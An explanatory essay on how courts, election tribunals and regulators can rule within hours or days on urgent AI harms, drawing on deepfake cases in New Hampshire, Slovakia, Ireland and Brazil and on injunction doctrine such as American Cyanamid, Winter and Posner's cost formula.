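# Rapid adjudication of urgent AI harms: how courts, election tribunals and regulators can act in hours or days

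## Which AI harms cannot wait for an ordinary court?

Rapid adjudication means deciding a dispute, at least provisionally, within hours or days of the complaint. A rapid adjudication body is a court, tribunal or commission that can issue a binding order on a disputed harm in that time. Courts have long had some way of doing this, for example to stop a neighbour from demolishing a wall or a newspaper from printing a secret. Artificial intelligence has added new kinds of urgent cases, because one person can now fake a politician's voice in an afternoon, and one badly designed product can injure thousands of people before a judge has looked at the case.

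On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received calls in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's urged them to "save" their vote for the general election in November. The voice was a deepfake, which is audio, image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls, and the caller ID falsely showed the number of a well-known former Democratic Party leader. In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire put the number of calls at about 10,000 and perhaps many more.

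The League of Women Voters, a civic group, sued with several voters who had received the calls. The dates below come from *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a docket published by Free Speech For People, co-counsel for the plaintiffs.

| Date | Event | Days after the calls |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2024 | Primary election | 2 |
| 14 March 2024 | Plaintiffs file suit | 53 |
| 26 April 2024 | Plaintiffs ask for a preliminary injunction | 96 |
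| 27 March 2025 | Judge refuses it | 431 |
| 20 November 2025 | Judgment against Kramer | 669 |

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The plaintiffs wanted one before the November 2024 general election, but the judge did not rule on their request until nearly five months after it. Slow courts were only part of the problem, because nobody sued before the primary and by day 53 there were no calls left to stop. The final judgment also settled little in practice. Kramer never answered the suit, so the plaintiffs won by default. He later said he would not pay the $22,500 the judge had awarded to three voters, according to an Associated Press report on First Amendment Watch. Five months earlier, a jury had acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking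 Biden*.

The suit took 20 months from filing to judgment, which was not unusual. In the year to 30 June 2026, the median civil case in the New Hampshire federal court took 19.2 months to end by any means, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). Across all US federal districts that median was 6.9 months, but cases that went to trial took a median of 33.7 months to get there. Only 1,462 of 355,243 cases (0.4%) reached trial in the year to 30 September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5. U.S. District Courts–Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition*. Trials come sooner in England and Wales, where the median claim above the small-claims level waited 57.4 weeks in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026), and 55.9 weeks in the quarter to June 2026, according to the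 Law Gazette (2026).

Both systems allow a judge to make an interim order, which is binding and preserves the status quo until the full case is decided. In some fields hardly anyone applies for one. The Ministry of Justice counted three applications to the High Court for new interim privacy injunctions in the second half of 2025, of which judges granted one. Those figures exclude defamation, harassment and any other claim a deepfake victim might bring, so they are at most weak evidence of how often victims seek interim orders.

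### Content, products and agents

What counts as urgent depends on what the AI has done. The robocall was a piece of content. A judge faces a different problem with an AI product that keeps behaving badly, or with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own by running code, sending messages or making payments.

The harm from online content grows with its audience, and most of that growth comes soon after posting. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goga, McCoy and Lauinger, 2023) tracked more than two million Facebook posts from US news sources before and during the Capitol riot of January 2021. Ninety per cent of all engagement came within 30 hours of posting. Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the riot, and those removals prevented less than 1% of the engagement otherwise expected.

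Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the same question by simulation in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. They let posts spread among about 10,000 simulated accounts and gave each illegal post a constant chance of removal at every step. If the average delay is τ, the share of illegal posts still online after time t is then e^(−t/τ). An average delay of 24 hours leaves 29% of the posts online at hour 30, when, on the Facebook figures, most of the people who will ever see a post have already seen it. With an average delay of six hours, fewer than 1% are left. In the simulations, removal within hours cut exposure sharply, while removal after a couple of weeks, the typical delay on most of the five platforms audited, did almost nothing. The model assumes that illegal posts are no more attractive than lawful ones, which is doubtful for a sensational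 fake about a candidate.

Deleting a copy of a fake is easier than correcting what people already believe, especially in the days before a vote. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The invented conversation included talk of buying votes from the Roma community, according to the Coalition For Women In Journalism's *Slovakia*. Šimečka and Tódová's newspaper denounced the recording at once. But it had come out during the 48 hours when Slovak media and politicians must keep silent about the election, and Meta's rules on manipulated media covered faked video but not faked audio, as Schneier (2023) pointed out in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*.

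De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reject some commentators' claim that the election Šimečka lost was the first swung by a deepfake. Distrustful supporters of the winner, Robert Fico, had avoided pollsters, so Šimečka's lead was probably smaller than it looked, and years of pro-Russian disinformation had already influenced voters. If complainants had to prove that a fake would change the result, no complaint would succeed in time, or perhaps at all. A narrower, workable test is whether the recording is false and is deceiving voters now.

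The company that carries an item of content is usually the one that can stop it, such as the telephone carrier for a robocall or the platform for a video. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. It stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Meta took the account down after a newspaper contacted it. Content on encrypted messaging services is harder to stop because often no moderator sees it. The Slovak clip seems to have spread widely on Telegram.

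A product's behaviour raises a different problem, because deleting one output does not stop the product from making more. Suppose an image tool will undress a photograph of anyone, as Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, did. The number of victims grows with the number of users and with each new trick they share, and an order to remove one picture does not protect the next person. The company can switch off the feature for everyone in one step and restore it if the order turns out to be wrong, so an interim order against a product is easier to reverse than it sounds, at least for the company. Pictures that have already left the tool must still be dealt with as items of content, with the problems described above. The judge also has to decide harder questions of fact, including what the system does in general and whether the company's repair will work.

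AI agents shorten the time available even further. An agent that has broken into somebody else's network can copy data, delete records or move money within minutes, and each step may make the next one possible. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, and an administrator can restore deleted records from a backup, but nobody can recall a leaked secret. The people able to intervene are the operator who started the agent, the company that runs the underlying model, the firm that rents out the computers, and the owner of the system under attack, who can cut the connection without asking anyone. A court that needs a day will act after most of the damage is done, but its order can still stop the operator from restarting the agent and prevent the logs from being deleted.

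### How a fast decision runs

Whatever the harm, the process is much the same and begins with a complaint, so the law has to settle who may bring one. In New Hampshire, a magistrate judge thought that the League of Women Voters had no right to seek the injunction. More than a year after the suit began, the district judge disagreed, calling the point "a close and difficult call". An election does not leave time for that argument, so a fast procedure needs a list of permitted complainants in advance.

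The first evidence is thin: the file or output itself, a statement from the person it depicts, screenshots, and perhaps an expert's quick opinion. In the most urgent cases, the judge hears only the complainant and makes an order without notice, meaning before the other side has had its say. Such orders are usually short-lived because the other side may have a good answer.

Nobody can establish the truth to the standard of a trial on this material, so the judge asks instead whether the complaint looks strong enough to act on for now and how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. The exact test varies from country to country. In the Kramer case, the plaintiffs failed at this stage. The judge held that they had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award cannot make good. He also found their request too vague. They had asked him to bar the defendants, nationwide, from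 sending any mass message that broke any applicable law, and such an order would probably have been very hard to enforce.

A takedown order is a narrower, usable order that requires a platform to remove or block specified material. In August 2026, a court in Chandigarh ordered Meta to remove an AI video of a Punjab legislator within 72 hours, according to the OECD's *Court Orders Meta to Remove Defamatory AI-Generated Video of Punjab MLA* (2026), an entry in a machine-written database of AI incidents. If the 2021 Facebook figures still hold, a post gets nine-tenths of its engagement in less than half the time the court allowed.

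An interim order leaves the dispute open until the merits decision, when the court rules on who is right after full evidence and argument. According to the OECD's *Delhi High Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Content* (2026), the court ordered the removal of some AI-generated posts about Raghav Chadha, a member of parliament, let others stand as legitimate criticism, and postponed its final ruling.

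Enforcement depends mostly on whom the order addresses. Someone who ignores a lawsuit will ignore an injunction too, and an anonymous uploader may never receive it. Platforms have assets and offices, and a periodic penalty, charged for each day of disobedience, gives them a reason to comply quickly. The last step is review, in which the losing side can ask another judge to reconsider the decision. Review must also be fast, or the provisional decision becomes final in practice. In England and Wales, the usual way to challenge a public authority is judicial review. According to Ministry of Justice figures, the 2025 cases that had reached a final decision took a mean of 148 days from application. That average will probably rise as the slower cases finish.

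### Who decides

An ordinary court can bind almost anyone and must give reasons, but it acts only when someone sues, and it has other cases to hear. An election tribunal hears only electoral disputes and keeps to the electoral calendar. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, for example, ordered the removal of a deepfake of the presidential candidate Flávio Bolsonaro in August 2026, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). Election administrators sometimes set deadlines without a hearing. In March 2026 the chief electoral officer of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu warned parties that unlawful AI content would be removed from their accounts within three hours of being detected or reported, as ThePrint reported in *Misleading, unlawful AI-generated political ads will be taken down*.

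A regulator can act without a lawsuit and can examine a whole product or platform, but it may not issue an order quickly. In the Connolly deepfake case, the Irish media regulator contacted Meta, asked what it had done and reminded it of its duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Connolly also complained to the Electoral Commission. The Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake ‘highlights gap in law’* (2025) reported that Jane Bourke, a Dublin lawyer, warned that meaningful legal action would be a challenge.

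Most removals never reach a court, election tribunal or regulator. A takedown notice is a request from a private person that, under some laws, starts a removal deadline for the platform. Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal material and seven days for other illegal material, while the Digital Services Act requires only that they act "expeditiously". A platform that applies such a rule is making a legal judgment, but unlike a court, it has its own liability to consider and may never hear from the person whose post it deletes.

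### Speed, error, lawful speech and power

Faster decisions leave less time to test the evidence. Truong and colleagues describe this trade-off for platforms, where faster removal can mean more false positives, and it applies to judges too. But waiting also leads to errors, such as under-removal, which is leaving unlawful material available after someone has properly reported it. Most of the harm from under-removal occurs on the first day.

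Overblocking is the opposite mistake, in which lawful material is removed or blocked because of an order, a notice or the fear of a penalty. Its scale is hard to measure. Truong and colleagues cite data on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden during two weeks of 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of those comments were legal. But they include comments that users deleted themselves and comments that broke a platform's rules without breaking the law, so the figures don't measure how much a legal deadline causes platforms to remove by mistake.

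Political capture occurs when those in power, or one party, control or use a body for their own advantage. Everyone protected by the Chandigarh, Delhi and Brazilian orders was a politician. This is unsurprising because election deepfakes target politicians, but politicians also have the most to gain from a quick way to delete criticism. De Nadal and Jančárik warn that alarm about deepfakes can lead to laws that governments then use to police political debate. They cite evidence that recent measures against misinformation, in countries including Germany and Hungary, have weakened protections for independent journalism. Politicians can also spread deepfakes, as prominent ones did with the fake recording in Slovakia.

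## When should a judge act before the facts are settled?

English and American courts have long had tests for deciding whether to risk wrongly intervening or wrongly holding back while the evidence is still limited. The leading cases concern surgical stitches and naval sonar, but judges would also start from them in disputes over AI models and, with some changes for cases involving speech, deepfakes.

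### The English and American tests

The English test comes from a patent dispute. American Cyanamid held a British patent on a dissolvable surgical stitch. In March 1973 it asked for an injunction to stop Ethicon, which supplied 80% of the British market, from launching a rival stitch before the trial. The first judge granted the injunction, the Court of Appeal lifted it, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, restored it in February 1975, so it took 23 months to settle what should happen before the trial.

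The Court of Appeal had lifted the order because, on the written evidence, Cyanamid had not shown that it would probably win. In *American Cyanamid Co -v- Ethicon Ltd*, Lord Diplock (1975) rejected that approach because nobody has cross-examined the witnesses at this stage, and he saw no point in trying the case on written evidence first. The claimant needs only a "serious question to be tried", meaning a claim that is not frivolous and has some real prospect of success, so a claimant with less than a 50% chance of winning can still get the order.

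The judge then asks whether damages after the trial would compensate the claimant and whether the defendant could pay them. If so, the judge normally refuses the injunction, however strong the claim. If not, the judge asks whether the claimant could compensate the defendant for a wrongful order. If the claimant could, the defendant's possible losses are no reason to refuse. Where damages might not adequately compensate one side or the other, the judge compares the harm to each, which English lawyers call the balance of convenience. When other factors are evenly balanced, Diplock advised preserving the status quo. He let the judge consider the strength of the two cases only as a last resort, and only where undisputed evidence shows that one is much stronger.

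In most urgent AI cases, a court would probably have to consider the balance of convenience, because damages would not be an adequate remedy. Money cannot reverse a candidate's election loss, and an anonymous uploader will not pay anyway. The status quo is a better guide for products than for content. An order against an unreleased AI model only postpones its launch, while an order against a popular one disrupts an established business and everyone who relies on the model. For a clip posted an hour ago, it is unclear whether preserving the status quo means leaving it up or taking it down.

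In English law, a judge may also require a stronger case if the interim order will in practice decide the dispute, as LawTeacher's *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* notes. An order made two days before a vote usually decides the dispute in this way. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge may not restrain publication before trial unless the claimant is likely to show that publication should not be allowed.

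The American test is stricter from the start. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), Chief Justice Roberts required a claimant to show that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because the noise can injure whales and dolphins. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm because the groups' claim was strong, but Roberts found that too lenient.

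The Court ruled against the groups on hardship and the public interest, without deciding whether their legal claim was valid. It accepted senior officers' predictions that the limits would undermine the training, although the Navy had never worked under them. Roberts also noted that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, so this was not a new activity with wholly unknown effects. An AI company's senior staff could similarly predict that a suspension would be ruinous, but the company could not point to a long record for a feature it released last week.

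Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, preferred a sliding scale, where a very strong claim needs less proof of harm. American courts still disagree about how rigid the test is. Lynch (2023) reports in *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law* that a few federal appeals courts have read *Winter* literally and made injunctions harder to get. Bray (2025) complains in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* that federal judges increasingly consider little besides the merits, the part of the case they know least about in the first week.

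### The cost of being wrong

Neither test specifies how a judge should weigh a weak claim against a terrible harm. In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf proposed that judges choose whichever course is likely to cause the smaller irreparable loss of rights. Judge Posner turned this rule into a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986).

Let P be the chance that the claimant is right. Let Hp be the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge refuses the order, and Hd the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. A refusal is a mistake only if the claimant is right, so its expected cost is P × Hp. Granting the order is a mistake only if the claimant is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × Hd. The judge should therefore grant the order only if

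P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

A judge weighs only the harm to each side that money could not later repair. If the two harms are equal, the claimant needs a better than even chance of winning.

Here are two invented cases, with harm measured in arbitrary units. In the first, a candidate says that a damaging recording is a deepfake and wants it taken down. In the second, someone wants to suspend a widely used AI model that may be dangerous but probably isn't.

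| Case | P | Hp | Hd | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of granting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 16 | Grant |
| AI model | 0.05 | 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 57 | Refuse |
| AI model, slightly higher P | 0.06 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 56.4 | Grant |

Rearranging the formula shows that the judge should act when P exceeds Hd / (Hp + Hd). This threshold is 40/140, or about 29%, for the deepfake and 60/1,060, or about 5.7%, for the model.

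*Winter* differs from the formula here. If "likely to succeed" means more likely than not, an American judge who follows Roberts literally would refuse to suspend the model at 5%, 6% or 40%, however large the danger. An English judge might doubt that a 6% chance is a real prospect. Posner said his formula summarized the factors courts already used and was not a new legal standard, but his colleague Luther Swygert dissented and accused him of rewriting the law of injunctions.

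### A probability nobody can measure in a day

In the deepfake example, a judge who can't decide whether P is 40% or 80% should grant the order either way, because both are well above 29%. But the model example depends on whether P is 5% or 6%, and no judge, and in most cases no expert, can find that out in a day.

Leubsdorf's own example was just as fragile. A poor man with a 40% chance of winning claims extra welfare payments, and neither side could recover its losses later if the judge got it wrong. Over the five months before judgment, he would lose food worth $160 to him if the judge refused the payments, and the agency would lose $100 if the judge granted them. The expected costs are $64 for refusing and $60 for granting, so the judge should grant. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, showed that the judge should still grant the order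 at 39% but not at 38%. She thought the percentage was a guess presented as a measurement, because no two lawsuits are alike and a judge has no long run of similar cases to count.

She also worried that a claimant could improve his chance of an order by saying that his loss is worth more to him. In the extreme case, the injunction would go to whichever side put the highest value on its loss. This matters for AI because both sides will have large numbers to cite. The claimant will point to a possible catastrophe, and the company to its millions of daily users. Another of her objections is weaker. She would exclude the man's savings from buying food in bulk because he could not resell the food at a profit, but resale is irrelevant because he was going to eat it.

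Her point about counting applies less to a specialist body. A tribunal that heard hundreds of complaints about faked recordings could learn how often these allegations turn out to be true, and use that base rate as its starting estimate in each new case. But someone would have to establish the truth afterwards, and most such disputes end once the vote is over. Detection software can shift the estimate, but it also makes errors.

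*Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) quotes a deeper criticism from Douglas Laycock, a leading scholar of legal remedies. Laycock argues that each harm in the formula covers a range of possible outcomes with different probabilities, so it is not a single number even in theory. He would have judges think in rougher terms, such as whether the case is strong, weak or wholly uncertain, and whether a later judgment can undo the harm.

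That seems right as a description of what a judge can honestly write in a ruling. The judge can still use the arithmetic in private to see which guess the decision depends on. If changing that guess by one percentage point changes the answer, more thought about the existing evidence won't help, and the judge needs either better evidence or a different order.

### What a short wait is worth

Posner used his formula to compare two choices, an injunction until trial or none. But a judge can also grant an order for a day or a week and then reconsider. Brooks (2023) thinks this chance to reconsider distinguishes preliminary hearings, and that courts should count the value of keeping their options open. Bray agrees that judges should learn as a case proceeds. He wants more injunctions that run for a fixed time, with milestones at which the judge would use new information to decide whether to end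 or extend them.

Waiting for even an imperfect test can greatly reduce the expected loss. In the earlier example with P at 5%, refusing was the better immediate choice, with an expected loss of 50. Suppose testers can examine the model in two days, using a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. After a flag, the chance of danger rises to about 32%, above the 5.7% threshold, and the judge suspends the model. After a clean result, it falls below 1%, and the judge leaves the model running. On average, missed dangers then add about 5 to the loss and false alarms about 6. If the harm would build up evenly over 100 days, the two-day wait adds 1, for a total of about 12 instead of 50.

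Waiting is worth much less if the harm comes at once. Most of a post's audience arrives within 30 hours, so a judge who leaves a suspected deepfake online for a day while an expert listens to it has more or less refused the order. The judge could instead block the clip for that day. Suppose a truthful uploader would lose 25 of the 40 units from a day's silence, because the vote is so soon. With a 40% chance that the recording is genuine, the expected loss is 10, against 16 for a block until trial. The one-day block therefore gains at most 6 over the longer one, and gains nothing if the expert is still undecided the next day.

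### Protecting the side that is not in the room

An order without notice is the riskiest kind, so English courts require the claimant to disclose every material fact, including those that weaken the claim. A candidate seeking to block a recording would have to tell the judge, for example, that the meeting in the recording did take place, or that one of two experts thought the voice was real. If the claimant hides such a fact, the judge will often cancel the order, even if honest evidence would have justified it. American professional rules put a similar duty on the claimant's lawyer when the other side is absent.

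Under Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may issue a temporary restraining order without notice only if sworn facts clearly show that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice, or why notice was not needed. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension. The court must hear both sides as early as it can, and the defendant can ask for an earlier hearing on two days' notice.

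Fourteen days, though short for a contract dispute, is far too long for an order to last without renewal during an election. An order made nine days before a vote could suppress a true recording until after the polls closed, before any renewal was due. A body that deals with election deepfakes would need orders that lapse within a day or two unless it renews them after hearing from the uploader.

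The second hearing can also disappoint because a judge who has already announced a view of the case tends to stick to it, an effect Bray calls lock-in. This is an argument for giving the second hearing to a different judge, if one is available.

The other protection is financial. Since the mid-19th century, English courts have required the claimant to promise to pay the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. In the United States, Rule 65 requires security, usually a bond, though according to Bray judges often do without it. In the stapler case, the distributor posted a $5 million bond. The manufacturer, already in trouble, filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction. Posner acknowledged that a payment on the bond might come too late to save the company, but said that a company with that fear should have asked for a bigger bond.

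Security changes both the claimant's incentives and the probability at which a judge should act. If the claimant in the model case could guarantee 50 of the company's 60 units of loss, only 10 would remain irreparable, and the judge should suspend the model at any probability above about 1%. One proposal would grant an injunction to anyone who has some claim on the merits and posts a bond covering the defendant's damages. Leubsdorf (2007) opposed it in *Preliminary Injunctions*, insisting that courts go on weighing the merits and the irreparable harm. He is surely right in AI cases, because under the proposal a rich company could pay to switch off a competitor's product for a while, but a teenager whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her could not afford an order at all. Courts that want to help the teenager have to waive the bond or set a nominal one, which leaves the defendant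 bearing more of the risk of a mistake.

### When the order silences someone

A bond cannot compensate the people who never got to hear the recording. American law addresses this harm through its rule against prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before a court has finally decided that it is unlawful.

The best-known case began in June 1971, when The New York Times started to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government sued, and on 15 June a federal judge ordered the newspaper to stop publishing while he considered the case. Four days later he refused a longer injunction, but the appeal court kept the ban in place. On 30 June, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled for the Times and The Washington Post by six votes to three. It held that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption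 against any prior restraint. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an order only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people.

Three levels of court decided the case in only 15 days, but the newspaper spent that time under a ban that turned out to be unjustified. Justice William Brennan thought even the temporary orders were unlawful. Justice John Harlan, who dissented, thought the Court had moved much too quickly to know what it was doing.

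Like the second example above, the government's argument relied on a harm so grave that even a modest chance of it seemed to justify an order. The formula can allow an order on that basis, but Stewart's test does not, because it requires near certainty however large the alleged harm. The case for requiring near certainty is that officials can always describe a grave danger, especially a secret one, and a judge with only a few days has no good way to check. If the government instead punishes the publisher after publication, the public at least has the information.

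The rule can delay relief in deepfake cases. American courts generally treat an interim order against an alleged libel as a prior restraint, although many will forbid its repetition once a final judgment has found it false and defamatory. A candidate with good evidence that a recording is fake may therefore have to wait for a merits decision that comes long after the vote. If a judge insisted on a 90% probability of fakery, the recording in the first example would stay online, with an expected harm of 60, to avoid an expected harm of 16 from taking it down.

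Defenders of prior restraint doctrine can answer that 16 is too low, because Hd counts only the harm to the uploader and not to the people who would have listened. Posner's formula can include them, because he treated the public interest as harm to third parties, which the judge adds to Hp or Hd. *Irreparable Benefits* (Lichtman 2007) likewise treats both as harms to society. Suppose that, in the deepfake case, losing a genuine recording does voters a harm of V. The expected harm from granting becomes 0.4 × (40 + V), which exceeds 60 once V exceeds 110. Voters are also harmed if a fake deceives them, and that harm should be added to Hp.

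The formula can include listeners' interests, but somebody has to argue for them at the hearing. Bray finds that judges give too much weight to harm to the parties, partly because the parties write the arguments about everyone else. In an urgent hearing over a politician's voice, the politician may be the only party present. Letting outsiders join the case helps a little, if they can do so within hours.

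Lichtman would add another missing factor, the gain that a wrong order gives the winner. If a court blocks the recording and it is real, the candidate keeps votes he should have lost, and no later judgment takes them away. That is a strong reason for caution when the claimant holds office. Lichtman is less convincing on the harm to speakers. He calls it ridiculous to think that money can't make up for silencing someone, and says a civil rights activist would often give up one Sunday's demonstration for the funds to hold ten the next week. He may be right about that, but ten demonstrations after the polls close can't replace one before, and the payment would go to the speaker even though voters are harmed too.

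A judge who cannot settle these questions by tomorrow can still order something less drastic than removal. If V is 120, removing the recording fails the test, because it prevents an expected harm of 60 but causes one of 64. A label saying that the candidate disputes the recording might prevent half of the deception, and would harm the uploader and the voters by only 20 in total if the recording is genuine. The label would then pass the test, preventing an expected harm of 30 and causing one of 8, though American courts treat forced labels as a free-speech question too.

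## How do election courts decide in hours?

Elections produce similar disputes on a known schedule, so legislators can settle in advance who may complain, what counts as a breach and how long the judge has to decide. Brazil has a branch of courts for election disputes, and AI fakes tested it heavily in the October 2026 general election.

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE, its Portuguese initials) organises national elections, writes the detailed campaign rules and judges disputes about them. It has seven justices: three from the Supreme Court, two from the next-highest court and two practising lawyers. Complaints about a presidential race go straight to the TSE, those about a governor's race start in a regional electoral court, and those about a mayor's race start with a local judge.

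### Seven days on paper

Article 96 of Brazil's Elections Law (Law 9.504/1997) sets out a shortened ("summary") procedure with tight deadlines and little room for witnesses or experts. Parties, coalitions, candidates and prosecutors may file complaints, but ordinary voters may not. This rule settles the question of standing on the first day, whereas that question took more than a year to settle in the New Hampshire robocall case.

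The accused party has 48 hours to answer, and the judge then has 24 hours to decide. The loser has 24 hours to appeal, the winner has 24 hours to reply, and the full court has 48 hours to rule. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the case takes seven days. If a judge misses a deadline, the complainant may take the case to the next higher court. During the campaign, weekends count toward these deadlines.

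In Brazil, a judge can issue an interim order before hearing the defence, because even three days is too long to wait for a first decision on a viral video. Platforms normally get at least 24 hours to comply, but the judge may shorten this in exceptional circumstances. For the 2022 run-off, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) gave platforms two hours to remove false claims about the voting process, reduced to one hour around voting day.

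Much of the speed comes from restricting what evidence the court will consider. In a dispute over how Meta distributed campaign posts, the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) held that an Article 96 case does not allow expert examination or complex technical proof. The complainant must file evidence that already shows the breach. That works for an illegal billboard, but someone who says a recording is fake may be unable to prove it without an expert.

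### Rules that save the judge time

The TSE responded by changing what the parties have to prove. Its campaign rules, Resolution 23.610/2019, contain two main provisions on AI. Article 9-B requires campaigns to label synthetic content prominently and name the technology they used. Article 9-C forbids deepfakes outright. Nobody may use digitally made or altered audio or video to create, replace or change a person's image or voice in order to help or harm a candidacy, even if the person consented, is dead or never existed.

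A clip may therefore be lawful if labelled, or unlawful even with a label, depending on whether the judge calls it a deepfake. Coura, Liz and Gomes, in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, criticised the rules for treating similar material differently. Deepfakes once required a real video, but generative AI can now produce the same material from scratch, so the old distinction makes little sense.

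In March 2026 the court added a stricter rule. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish or republish new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. According to the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, who drafted the change, wanted to rule out unwelcome surprises at the most critical moment. Whether or not he intended this, the 72 hours also fit the court's procedure, because a complaint filed that long before the vote may not get its first full decision until the vote begins.

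Under a flat ban, the judge does not have to make the hardest estimates in Posner's formula, which are how many voters a clip would deceive and how much its removal would hurt the uploader. The ban also blocks some legitimate content by design, such as an honest, labelled AI translation of a candidate's greeting, but this seems a modest drawback for a ban that lasts only four days around an election.

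The ban does not help judges decide whether a recording is synthetic. It may even cause more disputes over this, because a candidate embarrassed by a genuine recording can now get it removed by persuading a judge that it is AI-generated.

Another 2026 change makes this danger worse by letting the judge reverse the burden of proof when technical difficulty makes it excessively hard for the complainant to prove manipulation. The accused side must then show how and at what stages it used AI, and that the information is true. An advertising agency can produce its project files, but someone who leaked a real recording has no AI process to describe and may be unable to come forward without losing their job. The judge must give reasons for reversing the burden, which is some protection, but the leaker still has to answer within 48 hours.

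The resolution also lets electoral courts sign agreements with universities that employ digital forensics experts. It is unclear how those experts would fit into a procedure that does not allow for expert examination.

### A football match, a banker and a killer doll

On 13 June 2026 Lindbergh Farias, a member of Congress allied with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, posted an Instagram video of a football match that never took place. In the video, Lula's team beat the team of his rival Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and the son of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The caption linked the Bolsonaros to organised crime. Flávio's Liberal Party asked the TSE to remove the video, use its digital fingerprint to block copies automatically, and warn other platforms.

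Justice André Mendonça granted only part of this, according to the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). He ordered the removal of that one post within 24 hours, with a periodic penalty for non-compliance, and told Farias not to repost it without an AI label. He refused the automatic blocking because it could also block journalism and legitimate criticism. This order did not stop Farias from making the same attack in words or with the same video properly labelled.

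Brazilian civil procedure requires a probable right and a danger in waiting, and Mendonça accepted fairly little evidence of either. He agreed that satire alone gives a court no reason to intervene, but found that the people in the clip looked realistic, that it had no clear label, and that people watch short clips quickly and without context. Still, few voters seem likely to have believed that their 80-year-old president had played a match against his opponent. For the danger, Mendonça relied on the complaint's own numbers, which included 30,600 views, or roughly four for every hundred of Farias's 727,000 or so followers.

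The full court unanimously confirmed the order on 14 August, 62 days after the post. Most of Mendonça's opinion for that review repeated his interim reasoning word for word, and it cited no earlier case. This looks like the lock-in that worries Bray. Time pressure did less harm to the order itself, which was narrow and easy to obey, than to the full court's later review.

Mendonça added that claiming a candidate is close to criminals, or tolerates them, can be political criticism, but claiming that he took their money or attended a meeting with them is an allegation of fact and needs some basis in reality.

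That distinction helps explain the removal of the deepfake showing Flávio Bolsonaro with Daniel Vorcaro, the banker behind Banco Master, which collapsed in 2025 during a fraud investigation. An account called Brasil Sátira do Poder ("Brazil Satire of Power") had posted it, according to the OECD, and Mendonça ordered its removal as harmful misinformation. A cartoon of the two men arm in arm would express an opinion about them, but a realistic video appears to document a meeting. The account's name is a poor safeguard because it means little to someone who receives only the clip. Deciding quickly probably didn't make the ruling much less accurate, since a self-described satirist was unlikely to insist that the footage was real.

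The order from São Paulo state's regional electoral court is harder to defend. It required the removal of an AI video, posted by the politician Emídio de Souza and others in his party, that turned Governor Tarcísio de Freitas into Chucky, the killer doll from the horror films. According to the OECD's *Brazilian Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Political Attack Video*, the court treated the video as negative electoral propaganda and a misuse of AI.

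Nobody could mistake the governor for a doll, so there was no deception to justify fast removal. If the fault was a missing label, the court could have ordered one added without deleting the joke. Checking for a label takes seconds, so a judge in a hurry may do that instead of considering the harder and more important question of whether a caricature is fair comment.

### The Fortaleza deepfake

In an earlier case that moved slowly, the TSE considered whether deception matters at all. Evandro Leitão ran for mayor of Fortaleza, a large north-eastern city, in 2024. He posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo seemed to endorse him with the words "Closed with Leitão". A local judge fined him 15,000 reais, roughly $3,000. The regional court cancelled the fine because it thought the video could neither help nor harm a candidacy.

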